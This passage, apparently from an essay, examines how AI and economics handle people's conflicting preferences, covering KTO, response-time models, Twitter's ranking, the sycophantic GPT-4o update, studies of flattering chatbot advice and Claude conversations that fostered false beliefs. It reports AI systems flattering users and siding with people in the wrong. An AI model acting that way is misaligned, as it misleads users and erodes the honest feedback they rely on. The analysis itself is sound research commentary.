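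In practice, KTO probably does little of either. Its reference point measures how far the model has moved from where it started, which may be unrelated to what a user expected. Developers also choose the two weights, often to balance the numbers of good and bad examples, so the weights do not measure anyone's loss aversion.

The labels came from existing collections of feedback. In tests on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as or better than direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on pairs of answers. In much of this comparison, another language model, GPT-4, judged the answers. The results are good evidence that KTO trains capable chatbots, but they do not show that it finds what people value.

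Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved that when people disagree about which of two answers is better, and the weights are equal, the best model under KTO always gives the answer that the majority prefers. That may be a reasonable way to handle occasional errors. But when one person contradicts herself because of a bias, the answer she chooses more often may reflect that bias.

### Changing how people answer

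Another approach is to keep the algorithm's model of people and change people's answers to fit it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game in which a delivery vehicle moves around a grid. The vehicle loses 1 point for each move and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching the destination. Volunteers learned these rules, then compared pairs of short paths that usually stopped before the destination.

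Most algorithms assume that people prefer the path that earns more points, a total researchers call partial return. But people may also think about where the path leads, and so might prefer the path with less regret, meaning that its moves gave up fewer of the points the vehicle could have earned in the whole game.

Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the destination. On path A, it takes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins. On path B, it takes three moves towards the destination and picks up none.

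| | Points on the path | Points after finishing the journey | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | −3 + 2 = −1 | −1 − 8 + 50 = 41 | 4 |
| Path B | −3 | −3 − 2 + 50 = 45 | 0 |

With β at 1, an algorithm that assumes partial return predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time, while one that assumes regret predicts that they will choose B 98% of the time. If most people choose B because it leads to the destination, the first algorithm will infer that they dislike coins, no matter how many answers it collects.

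Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried several ways of getting people to answer by one rule or the other. They checked whether the answers fitted the intended rule better than a control group's did, and whether the algorithm then learned a reward function that led to better play:

| What they changed | Answers, when aiming for partial return | Answers, when aiming for regret | Learned reward function |
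|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's partial return or regret | Closer | Closer | Better for both |
| Taught people to calculate it | Closer | Closer | Worse for partial return, better for regret |
| Taught this in one game, then tested people in another | Closer | No clear change | Better for both |
| Changed the wording of the question | Slightly closer | No significant change | Better for both |

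The change of wording was small. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered a question about either immediate outcomes or good decision-making. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, the new wording did not significantly move answers towards either intended rule, though one question did significantly move them towards a rule the researchers were not aiming for.

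The first experiment had about 40 people in each group, but the others had only 9 or 10. The researchers judged the improvements in the learned reward functions from graphs, without a statistical test. They also concluded that all the training helped the algorithm learn a better reward function, which contradicts their result for people who learned to calculate partial return in the game they were tested on.

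The volunteers were real people, but their "true" preference was the points system they had just learned. The researchers could therefore change how people answered without having to ask what they wanted. This would be much harder with someone whose values are in doubt. A researcher could teach the owner of a mug to price it as if she did not own it, and her buying and selling prices might then agree. But the researcher would have decided that her attachment to the mug should not count. The method can remove a systematic conflict from the data, provided someone else chooses which of the conflicting preferences to keep.

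### People who are still finding out what they like

Some inconsistent choices come from inexperience. Someone new to films might try comedies, westerns and musicals before discovering that she likes thrillers best. An algorithm that treated all her choices alike would mistake her early experiments for preferences.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove what an observer can infer about the preferences of a person who is still learning what she likes, which depends on how she learns. They assume that she has a fixed reward function, which she discovers by trying things, and that the observer sees her choices but not how much she enjoys them.

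One possibility is that her average loss from not always picking the best film shrinks towards zero, a property called "no regret". The observer can then do nearly as well as she does by assuming that her latest choice is her favourite. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than hers.

But the observer can't learn how much she likes anything else. If she watches only thrillers, she may hate comedies or like them just as much, and the difference would matter if there were no thrillers left to watch.

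Her occasional choice of a comedy becomes informative if she follows the softmax rule and her estimates of her own enjoyment approach the truth. Suppose that over many evenings she picks thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10%. With β at 1, the observer infers that thrillers are worth about 0.7 more to her than comedies, and comedies about 1.1 more than westerns. Her early mistakes distort these figures less as she watches more films. If her total error grows with the square root of the number of films, the average error falls from 0.1 after 100 films to 0.01 after 10,000.

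These results are proofs without data from people, and an estimate counts as correct if it matches the reward function that the proofs assume. They apply to conflicts that experience removes. Some conflicts do fade, as when people who play the same bets repeatedly stop reversing their preferences in one direction. But in Ariely and colleagues' experiments, arbitrary numbers still affected prices after people gained experience, and a woman who has smoked for twenty years already knows what cigarettes are like. If her choices settle on a habit that she regrets, the observer will infer that she prefers it.

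### How response times could help

Response times could help to separate how strongly a person prefers an option from how carefully she chooses, which choices alone cannot do. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain quick decisions, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one of them by enough. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed v, the difference in utility, and she decides when it reaches a boundary b on either side. A careful person has a higher b. The model implies

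probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

average time = (b / v) × tanh(bv)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. The first line is the softmax rule again, with 2b in place of β. Two people can therefore make the same choices at very different speeds:

| | Difference in utility, v | Boundary, b | How often she picks A | Average time (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preference, careful | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
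| Strong preference, careless | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |

In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use this idea to combine the preferences of different people. Suppose 30% of raters prefer answer A by 4 units of utility and 70% prefer answer B by 1. On average, A is better by 0.5. But with a b of 0.5, A gets only 48% of the choices, so a standard reward model ranks B slightly higher. However, the raters who prefer A decide about twice as fast because their preference is stronger.

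Echenique and colleagues use each person's response time to estimate how strong her preference is. They prove that, with enough data, the average of these estimates approaches the true average preference, even if every rater is anonymous and makes only one choice. The proof assumes that all raters need the same amount of evidence before they choose. If some are more cautious than others, the method could underestimate how strong their preferences are.

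Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use response times to predict a new person's choices. They train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, to work from a few examples of that person's choices without further training. They argue that choices alone are not enough, though their proof covers only a simplified one-layer network. In simulations with GPT-2, an early language model, adding response times raised accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% for unfamiliar kinds of people but lowered it from 92.5% to 90.5% for familiar kinds.

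*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker assumption. It compares response times only within groups of similar choices, such as those by one rater, and assumes that the quicker choices in each group usually reflect stronger preferences. In simulations, the method needed only 61–83% as much data as a standard reward model to do equally well.

The results with real people are less consistent:

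| | Who supplied the data | What counted as correct | Effect of response times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echenique and colleagues | 98 people choosing between a reward that day and a larger one later | The average of the preferences fitted to each person's choices | Similarity to the correct answer rose from about 0.993 to 0.998, where 1 is perfect |
| Sun and colleagues | 42 people choosing between pairs of foods | The choices they made | With 16 example choices, accuracy for new people rose from 63.1% to 70.5% |
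| Kaufmann and colleagues | 227 crowdworkers comparing answers to prompts | Other labels from the same collection, and a separate benchmark | No useful improvement |

The negative result matters because the crowdworkers' task most resembles the way companies train chatbots. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the times were misleading because the workers also had to rate each answer's qualities and justify their preferences. Simpler tasks might give better results, but this needs to be tested.

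Using agreement between raters as the sign of a strong preference did help. When Kaufmann and colleagues tried it, the reward model's score on the separate benchmark rose by 3 percentage points, and the model matched the standard one with about 30% fewer comparisons. But raters who share a bias will also agree with each other. Most people give the same wrong answer to the puzzle about Linda the bank teller, so this method would treat that answer as a strong preference.

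The other two studies have a similar limitation. In the study of sooner and later rewards, the "correct" preferences came from fitting the softmax rule to people's choices. If someone took the immediate money because of present bias, her bias became part of her "correct" preferences. Predicting people's food choices also cannot show whether they would endorse those choices.

These methods can distinguish strong preferences from weak ones and combine the views of people who differ, but they may misread someone whose own desires conflict. A smoker who lights up without thinking decides quickly, so the drift-diffusion model implies that she strongly prefers to smoke. If she hesitates for a long time, the model implies that she hardly cares either way, though she may badly want both to smoke and to quit.

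## What recommender systems and chatbots show about learning from feedback

Recommender systems and chatbots learn from the choices of hundreds of millions of people. Video apps learn from what people watch, and chatbots learn partly from which answers people mark as good. These users have no programmed reward function to check the results against, but researchers can compare different kinds of evidence, such as how long people use a product and whether they say they want what it shows them.

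### Why a longer visit can be a worse one

Suppose a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. Her host might conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, when she actually hopes he will move it out of reach. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that online platforms make the same mistake when they treat time spent as a measure of what users want. Even a platform run solely for its users' benefit can make this mistake. In the paper's model, such a platform cannot observe how much users benefit, so it maximises the length of their visits instead.

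The model is a dual-self model, in which each user has a reflective self and an impulsive one. A user views items one at a time. Each item is worth v to her reflective self while she is still interested, but takes time that she could have spent on something worth W. After each item, her interest continues with probability q. Once it ends, further items are worth nothing to her but still cost her W each. She may watch them anyway, because each item has a probability p of appealing to her impulsive self, who goes straight on to the next one. On average:

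items viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items she views while interested, and the second covers the ones she views afterwards. With v at 2 and W at 1, a platform could lengthen her visits in two ways:

| | q | p | Items while interested | Items afterwards | Total items | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
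| Original content | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Content that is harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Content that stays interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Both changes lengthen her visits from five items to nine. One nearly doubles her benefit and the other removes most of it, but a platform that measured only visit length could not tell them apart.

If the platform keeps raising p, her visits grow to ten items and her benefit falls to zero. Any further increase makes her stop visiting, because her reflective self decides whether to open the app. The platform would see its figures improve steadily until one of its heaviest users suddenly quit.

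Content that is hard to put down is often also better. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p. Her benefit then grows from 5 to a peak of about 6.5, when she views 6.2 items per visit, and falls to zero when she views about 14.5. Longer visits indicate more benefit up to the peak and less beyond it, but the length of a visit doesn't show where the peak is.

These results are theoretical and do not establish that any real platform has gone past the peak. Kleinberg and colleagues do cite experiments in which researchers induced people to give up social media. Those people were no less happy, and some seemed happier. The model also assumes that only the reflective self's benefit counts. If the impulsive self's enjoyment counted too, the four extra items in the table might be worth something.

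### What Twitter's ranking amplified

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted to see. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for instance by replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes.

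Over two weeks in February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users in the United States through a crowdworking site. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then went through all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

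The table gives the difference between the algorithm's selection and the most recent tweets, in standard deviations:

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger that the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The tweets the algorithm selected were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations in each case, and they left readers feeling slightly worse about those opponents. The most recent tweets all came from accounts that users had chosen to follow, so a user who followed angry people would see angry tweets there too. The differences are therefore in addition to any effect of whom users chose to follow.

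Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, and only its political tweets conflicted with what they said they wanted. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when it ranked tweets by engagement than when it showed the most recent ones. As in the model, the impulsive self seems to read political arguments that the reflective self would rather avoid.

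But the evidence on time spent comes from separate experiments and covers the whole feed. Some users may enjoy political fights and account for much of the extra time, while others dislike them and account for the low ratings. To find a conflict within one person, researchers would need to know which tweets she lingered on and which she said she wanted. Even then, she might reply to a tweet because she thought it was wrong, without wanting to see more like it.

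### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed from the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, keeping the ten that person most wanted to see. It had less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's feed, and it made readers happier.

Most of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Tweets that attacked the other side were about as common as before. A system that followed people's stated preferences might therefore show them even less of what their opponents think. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

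Whether that would be a bad outcome depends on why people gave those answers. A woman who says she does not want to see her opponents' tweets may have concluded that they waste her time, or she may dislike hearing that she is wrong. Survey answers can be as impulsive as clicks, particularly when someone has 20 tweets to rate.

The direction of the effect also seems to depend on which groups researchers study. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with research on Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion and found that ranking by engagement showed people more content from their own group than ranking by stated preferences did. This may be because people favour their own race or religion without meaning to, but their own political side deliberately.

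Milli and colleagues made a small change to the simulated feed that greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own political side. When a user wanted to see several tweets equally, the researchers picked the ones without hostility towards political opponents instead of picking at random. But they had to decide that hostility was bad, because the users' ratings did not distinguish between those tweets.

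The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had already picked about half of them. Users might welcome civil tweets from their opponents if the pool contained more of them. Nobody used the simulated feed, so the study can't show whether people would have spent less time on it or been more satisfied after a month. Short-term reactions to tweets may also fade. In an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that lasted up to three months, Andrew Guess and colleagues found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on how hostile people felt towards the other side.

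Few users tell platforms what they want by filling in surveys or pressing "do not recommend". Some researchers have therefore looked for signs of reflective preferences in behaviour, for example by modelling when people return to a platform. This approach fits the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which the reflective self decides whether to visit. Return visits would be a weaker sign of reflective preferences for someone who opens the app out of habit every time she waits for a bus.

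### The GPT-4o update

Chatbot users can give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, which seems closer to a considered judgement than lingering on a tweet. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran ChatGPT. The update made the model much more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of candour. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

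OpenAI trains its chatbots with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that score each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In a made-up example of how this might happen, the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the signal from users' ratings gives the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If ratings count for a fifth as much as the main signal, the frank answer scores higher, by 9 to 7.8. If they count for three-fifths as much, the flattering answer scores higher, by 11.4 to 11. Training then pushes the model toward the flattering answer instead of the frank one, even though each signal's scores are unchanged.

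Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it doesn't measure how much the ratings contributed. The update also changed how the chatbot used its memory of earlier conversations, which OpenAI says can make sycophancy worse in some cases. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI put more of the blame on feedback, saying the company had focused too much on the short term and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

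That explanation is plausible, because a thumbs-up rates only one answer. A user might enjoy every compliment and still not want a chatbot that compliments everything she writes, since she would then learn nothing from its praise. But the users who liked the update and the testers who doubted it were different people, so they may have wanted different things from a chatbot.

### Flattering advice

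Randomised experiments can separate the effect of flattery from differences between the people who receive it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

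The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined that they had written one of four such posts, and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the person's behaviour either as justified or as unjustified. The table compares people who got the flattering version with people who got the critical one:

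| | Imagined dispute | Their own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| How far they thought they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the answers' quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the model again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

In the *Science* version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 participants and again find that a single flattering interaction made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship.

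A reward model that learned from these quality ratings would favour the flattering answers. It is less certain that those answers served people worse. The forum's verdict is a reasonable standard for the imagined disputes, but in the second experiment the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also measured what participants intended to do, not whether they made amends.

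The comparison was with a critical chatbot, not a neutral one. A chatbot that treats a user's behaviour as "morally unacceptable" could make the user more apologetic than they should be, and they might well rate it lower for that. Some of the gap in ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of unfair criticism.

Participants described the flattering model as objective and fair about as often as the critical one. This suggests that many of them did not knowingly prefer flattery to an honest opinion. They may have rated the flattering model highly because they believed it was honest, as Beth might set out for the noodle shop because she believed it was open. If so, the ratings reflect a false belief more than a conflict between two sets of values, and people might lower them after learning how the model had been instructed. Someone who would still give the same rating does prefer reassurance,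 and a developer would have to decide whether to provide it.

### Approval before and after acting

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied what users thought of conversations that might undermine their judgement. They used an automated classifier to look for three kinds of risk in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Claude could lead a user to false beliefs, make a value judgement for her, or script an action that ought to depend on her own values, such as a message ending a relationship.

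Severe cases were rare. Anthropic puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. To find out whether users approved, the researchers applied the same classifier to a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for the whole sample:

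| | Moderate or severe risk | Signs that the harm had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then later wrote things to Claude like "it wasn't me". This resembles the time inconsistency of the woman who agreed in March to give a talk in November. People seem to like having someone else decide for them at first, but to stop liking it when they have to live with the decision.

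The table does not follow the same people over time, however. Its two columns cover different sets of conversations, probably mostly from different users. The classifier often detected harm from expressions of regret, so low ratings in those cases are to be expected. Someone who was happy with the message she sent might never have mentioned it again. The sample also leaves out everyone who gave no rating. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so it cannot show whether the user would have preferred a different answer.

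Asking for feedback later helps only if people have found out by then what went wrong, so false beliefs are the most worrying case for this approach. Users who had adopted a conspiracy theory and apparently acted on it still gave high ratings, because most of them still believed it.

Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment partly as acting against one's own values, which they think people have to discover for themselves. They acknowledge that the high ratings could instead reflect a lasting wish to defer to others. A person who sincerely wants to hand over her decisions would not contradict herself by approving of a chatbot that made them.

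High approval also doesn't necessarily mean that people benefit over time. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use that found no discernible long-term benefit to users' psychological health or well-being. In one trial, people readily followed the personal advice they got.

A company can still collect such ratings without training its chatbot to satisfy them. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model, that the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and checked which answers the preference model scored highest. Disempowering answers were about as common among its top choices as among answers picked at random. The preference model therefore did not reproduce the bias in users' ratings, but it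 did not make disempowering answers less common either. The prompts were artificial and the automated grader was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Developers often show the same answers to several people, so disagreement between raters is easy to measure. Disagreement alone doesn't show that the raters have different values, because raters with identical values will also disagree if each chooses with some random error.

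Suppose a rater picks answer A over answer B 73% of the time. If she judges the same pair twice, and the first judgement does not affect the second, she will contradict herself 2 × 0.73 × 0.27, or 39%, of the time. Two such raters will disagree with each other at exactly the same rate. In general, if one rater picks A with probability a and another with probability b:

disagreement between them = average rate of self-contradiction + (a − b)²

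Only the last term comes from a difference between the raters. If one rater picks A 90% of the time and the other picks it 10% of the time, each contradicts herself in 18% of repeated judgements, while the two disagree with each other in 82%.

In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three raters gave each item one of four labels. All three agreed on 39% of the items, two agreed on 53%, and all three differed on 8%. Random guessing would have produced full agreement on only 6%. The raters' agreement rates imply that two raters picked at random disagreed on about 43% of items. If each rater would have changed 43% of her own labels on a second look, they could all have had the same preferences. But if each would have changed hardly any, most of the disagreement came from differences between the raters.

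*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports how consistently people rated the similarity of two texts, both compared with other raters and compared with their own earlier ratings. Agreement between raters was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When the same rater saw a pair again in reverse order, the ratings were highly consistent. So these raters seem to have had different but stable ideas of what counts as a similar meaning. Preferences may be less stable than judgements of similarity.

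Consistency can also depend on which part of a judgement researchers check. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment did in the story. When the reader repeated the task months later, the divisions fell in much the same places, but the labels differed in every myth. Because this was a single reader doing an unusual task, the result can't be used to estimate how consistent people are when they compare chatbot answers. A gap of several months makes raters less likely to repeat an answer from memory than a gap of ten minutes, but they may also have changed their minds for good reasons.

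Asking people to repeat judgements also takes time that they could spend on new ones. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes looking instead for cycles in a rater's existing judgements, which can expose a contradiction without repeating any pair. However, a rater who chose at random when comparing three sentences in pairs would produce a cycle only a quarter of the time, while she would contradict herself on half of all repeated pairs. A cycle may also mean that the rater changed her criterion, for instance by judging two pairs on grammar and the third on how well the sentences read.

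Hesitation may offer another clue. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two chatbot answers before choosing one. Those who went back and forth between the answers at least twice were more likely to disagree with other raters, while those who agreed were more likely to re-read. Going back and forth could mean that a rater was torn between two things they wanted from an answer, or only that the answers were hard to tell apart.

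Repeating a question can reveal random error or a change of mind, but not a conflict that produces the same answer every time. A woman who enjoys hearing from a chatbot that her quarrel with her sister was not her fault may give that answer a thumbs-up today and again next week. A developer would learn more by waiting until the sisters have not spoken for a month and then asking her whether the advice was good. She might say she wishes the chatbot had told her to apologise. But if she still believed her sister was entirely to blame, she would probably give the answer another thumbs-up.

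## Arguments about which conflicting preferences should count

If a user likes a chatbot's advice on the day but regrets it a month later, the developer has two conflicting judgements, and collecting more of each will not settle which to use. Economists who evaluate policies faced the same problem when experiments showed how often people's choices conflict. If a person's choices all fit one utility function, economists can say that a policy is good for her when it gets her more of what she would choose. When her choices conflict, they need another rule, and the search for one is called behavioural welfare economics. AI researchers have since proposed rules of their own.

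### Counting only unambiguous choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest relying on the preferences that a person shows consistently across her choices. In their terms, she unambiguously chooses one option over another if she never picks the second when the first is available. They describe each decision as a set of options plus an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may affect what she picks but should not affect judgements of how well off she is. Examples are when she chooses and which option is the status quo.

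Suppose again that a woman would pay at most $3 for a mug and would sell one for no less than $7. If we treat ownership as an ancillary condition, every trade is a choice between ending up with a mug and ending up with some money:

| Sum of money | What she picks if she has no mug | What she picks if she owns one | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Mug | Mug | The mug is better |
| $5 | Money | Mug | None |
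| $8 | Money | Money | The money is better |

An assistant could therefore buy her a mug for $2, or sell hers for $8, without asking. At $5 it has no guidance. The method also works for people who set a higher price when buying than when selling, whose choices the committee with vetoes could not explain. Their choices also conflict at prices between the two, so the mug and the money are unranked at those prices.

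Even without a ranking, the assistant should not choose arbitrarily. Suppose it sells her mug for $5 and later buys another for $6. Her choices do not rank the options in either trade, but the two trades together leave her plainly worse off, since she has a mug again but $1 less. The assistant could avoid this by remembering what it has given up, as in Petersen's rule, or by trading only when her choices favour the trade. Under the second approach, it will do exactly what she would do at $5, including making her mistakes.

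Unambiguous choices can never form a cycle. Bernheim and Rangel prove this by assuming only that a person will pick something from any finite set of options. The woman with three cups of coffee, for example, picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. If all three preferences were unambiguous, she could not pick any cup when offered all three, because each would rank below another. But she has to pick one. If she picks A, she has chosen A when C was available and C when A was available, so A and C are unranked. A still ranks above B, and B above C.

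Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no rule can rank more pairs than theirs without sometimes overruling a choice. That is a strength if we trust a person's choices, but a serious weakness in the case of the smoker. If she buys cigarettes every day, she unambiguously chooses smoking over abstaining, so the rule ranks smoking higher. If she holds out for one day, the rule no longer ranks either option above the other, and it would rank abstaining higher only if she gave up smoking entirely.

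The rule also breaks down when people make random errors. Someone who errs as the softmax model assumes will eventually pick every option over every other, so the rule can't rank any of them. Bernheim and Rangel allow for this by letting the analyst exclude some choices, such as those she made while confused or manipulated, but the analyst needs a reason to exclude them. When someone chooses one thing in advance and another on the day, some people will say that she is free of temptation only when she chooses early, and others that she properly appreciates the reward only when she chooses late. Bernheim and Rangel accept that choices alone cannot settle this, and they would keep both. A system that followed their approach would have no reason to favour Sunday's plan for the tax return over Thursday's.

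### Removing the mistakes

Many behavioural economists treat inconsistency as a sign of error and try to work out what the person would have chosen without the error. In an influential version of this approach, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler ask what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises the general approach.

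Sometimes it is easy to tell which preference should count. Energy companies sell the same product under different tariffs, some so complicated that customers fail to find the cheapest. Infante and colleagues agree that we can call choosing a more expensive tariff a mistake, since hardly anyone wants to pay more for the same electricity.

In other cases we may agree that something has gone wrong without knowing what would have been right. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day. Being hungry now is a poor reason for wanting a different snack next week. But that doesn't show that the healthy snack is the correct choice, just as the gap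 between sellers' and choosers' prices for mugs doesn't show that either price is correct.

Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes an "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts them. They see no psychological evidence for such an agent. In their thought experiment, Joe picks whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe, but perfect attention, information, reasoning and self-control. He knows how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he cannot work out from these facts alone how much enjoyment a given improvement in health is worth. If nothing else in Joe's outlook settles that, SuperReasoner may have no answer, and he too may take whichever is in front.

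Daniel Hausman, a philosopher who defends a form of purification, replied that it needs no inner agent. Suppose a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it, and regrets each one. We can say that she would skip the binges if she were rational, without claiming that any part of her brain already reasons perfectly. This seems right. We can also say what someone would believe if her beliefs were consistent without supposing that a consistent believer lives inside her. (In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.)

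But the binges are an easy case because the woman's concern, knowledge and regret all support the same choice. The mug owner could make her prices consistent by settling on any price from $3 to $7, and she may have no other attitude that favours one of these. Purification works best when a person already has a view about which of her choices was the mistake.

### Protecting opportunity

Sugden himself gives up the aim of satisfying preferences. According to the review *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, he wants to replace utilitarianism as the ethical basis of economics with "contractarianism", which looks for arrangements that each person could agree to. He thinks it is good for people to have more opportunities to get whatever they may turn out to want, even if those wants are inconsistent. An assistant that followed him would tell the mug owner about the $5 offer, keep it open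 for as long as possible, and let her decide.

The obvious objection is that people sometimes want fewer opportunities, as the savers in Christmas clubs did. Sugden answers that a responsible person treats her later choices as her own, even when she had planned something else, and so does not ask for protection from them. Some people may see themselves this way, but a smoker who asks a friend to hide her cigarettes does not. We could count the ability to restrict her later choices as another opportunity, but if she then asks for the cigarettes back, the friend can't honour both requests.

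An assistant also cannot always leave the decision to the person. Sunstein and Thaler point out that a cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter, and in Joe's case that choice determines what he eats for lunch. The assistant could put the options in a random order to avoid steering him, but then it would be choosing his lunch at random.

### Preferences about preferences

Someone who wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't has a preference about her own preferences, which may be the best evidence of which conflicting preference she endorses. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, who had helped prove that behaviour alone cannot identify values, published a research agenda for using such evidence to help build a utility function. It starts from "partial preferences", comparisons a person makes in her head between two imagined situations that differ in a few respects. The proposed system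 collects these, partly by asking brief hypothetical questions, gives each a weight, and combines them. Her preferences about her preferences, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences, can then change the weights.

Suppose a smoker's wish to smoke has a weight of 5 and her wish to be healthy has a weight of 4, so the wish to smoke prevails. If she also wants her cravings to count for half as much, the weight of her wish to smoke falls to 2.5 and the wish to be healthy prevails.

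This has an advantage over purification because her own standards identify the mistake. But meta-preferences can conflict too, and the result may depend on which the system applies first. Suppose she also wants to drop the weaker of any two opposing wishes. If the system halves her cravings first, the wish to smoke falls from 5 to 2.5, below the wish to be healthy at 4, so the system drops the wish to smoke. If it drops the weaker wish first, it removes the wish to be healthy, and the wish to smoke remains unopposed even after it is halved. Both procedures follow her instructions. She could say which should come first, but that would be another preference, and it might change too.

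People's answers may also depend on how the system asks. What students would pay for wine depended on their social security numbers, and some people changed their minds about Allais's gambles after hearing an argument. Questions about what sort of person one wants to be are more abstract, so there is no obvious reason to expect steadier answers to them. Armstrong prefers short hypotheticals partly because a long series of questions could lead a person to almost any conclusion. He also aims only for an adequate utility function, not a uniquely correct one. This is sensible, but two adequate functions could still give different answers about whether to bring a smoker cigarettes.

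Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, relies on what people would want if they knew more, had thought for longer and were more like the people they hope to be. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box B better serves his wish. Most people would be happy with extrapolation that corrects a plain mistake of fact like this one.

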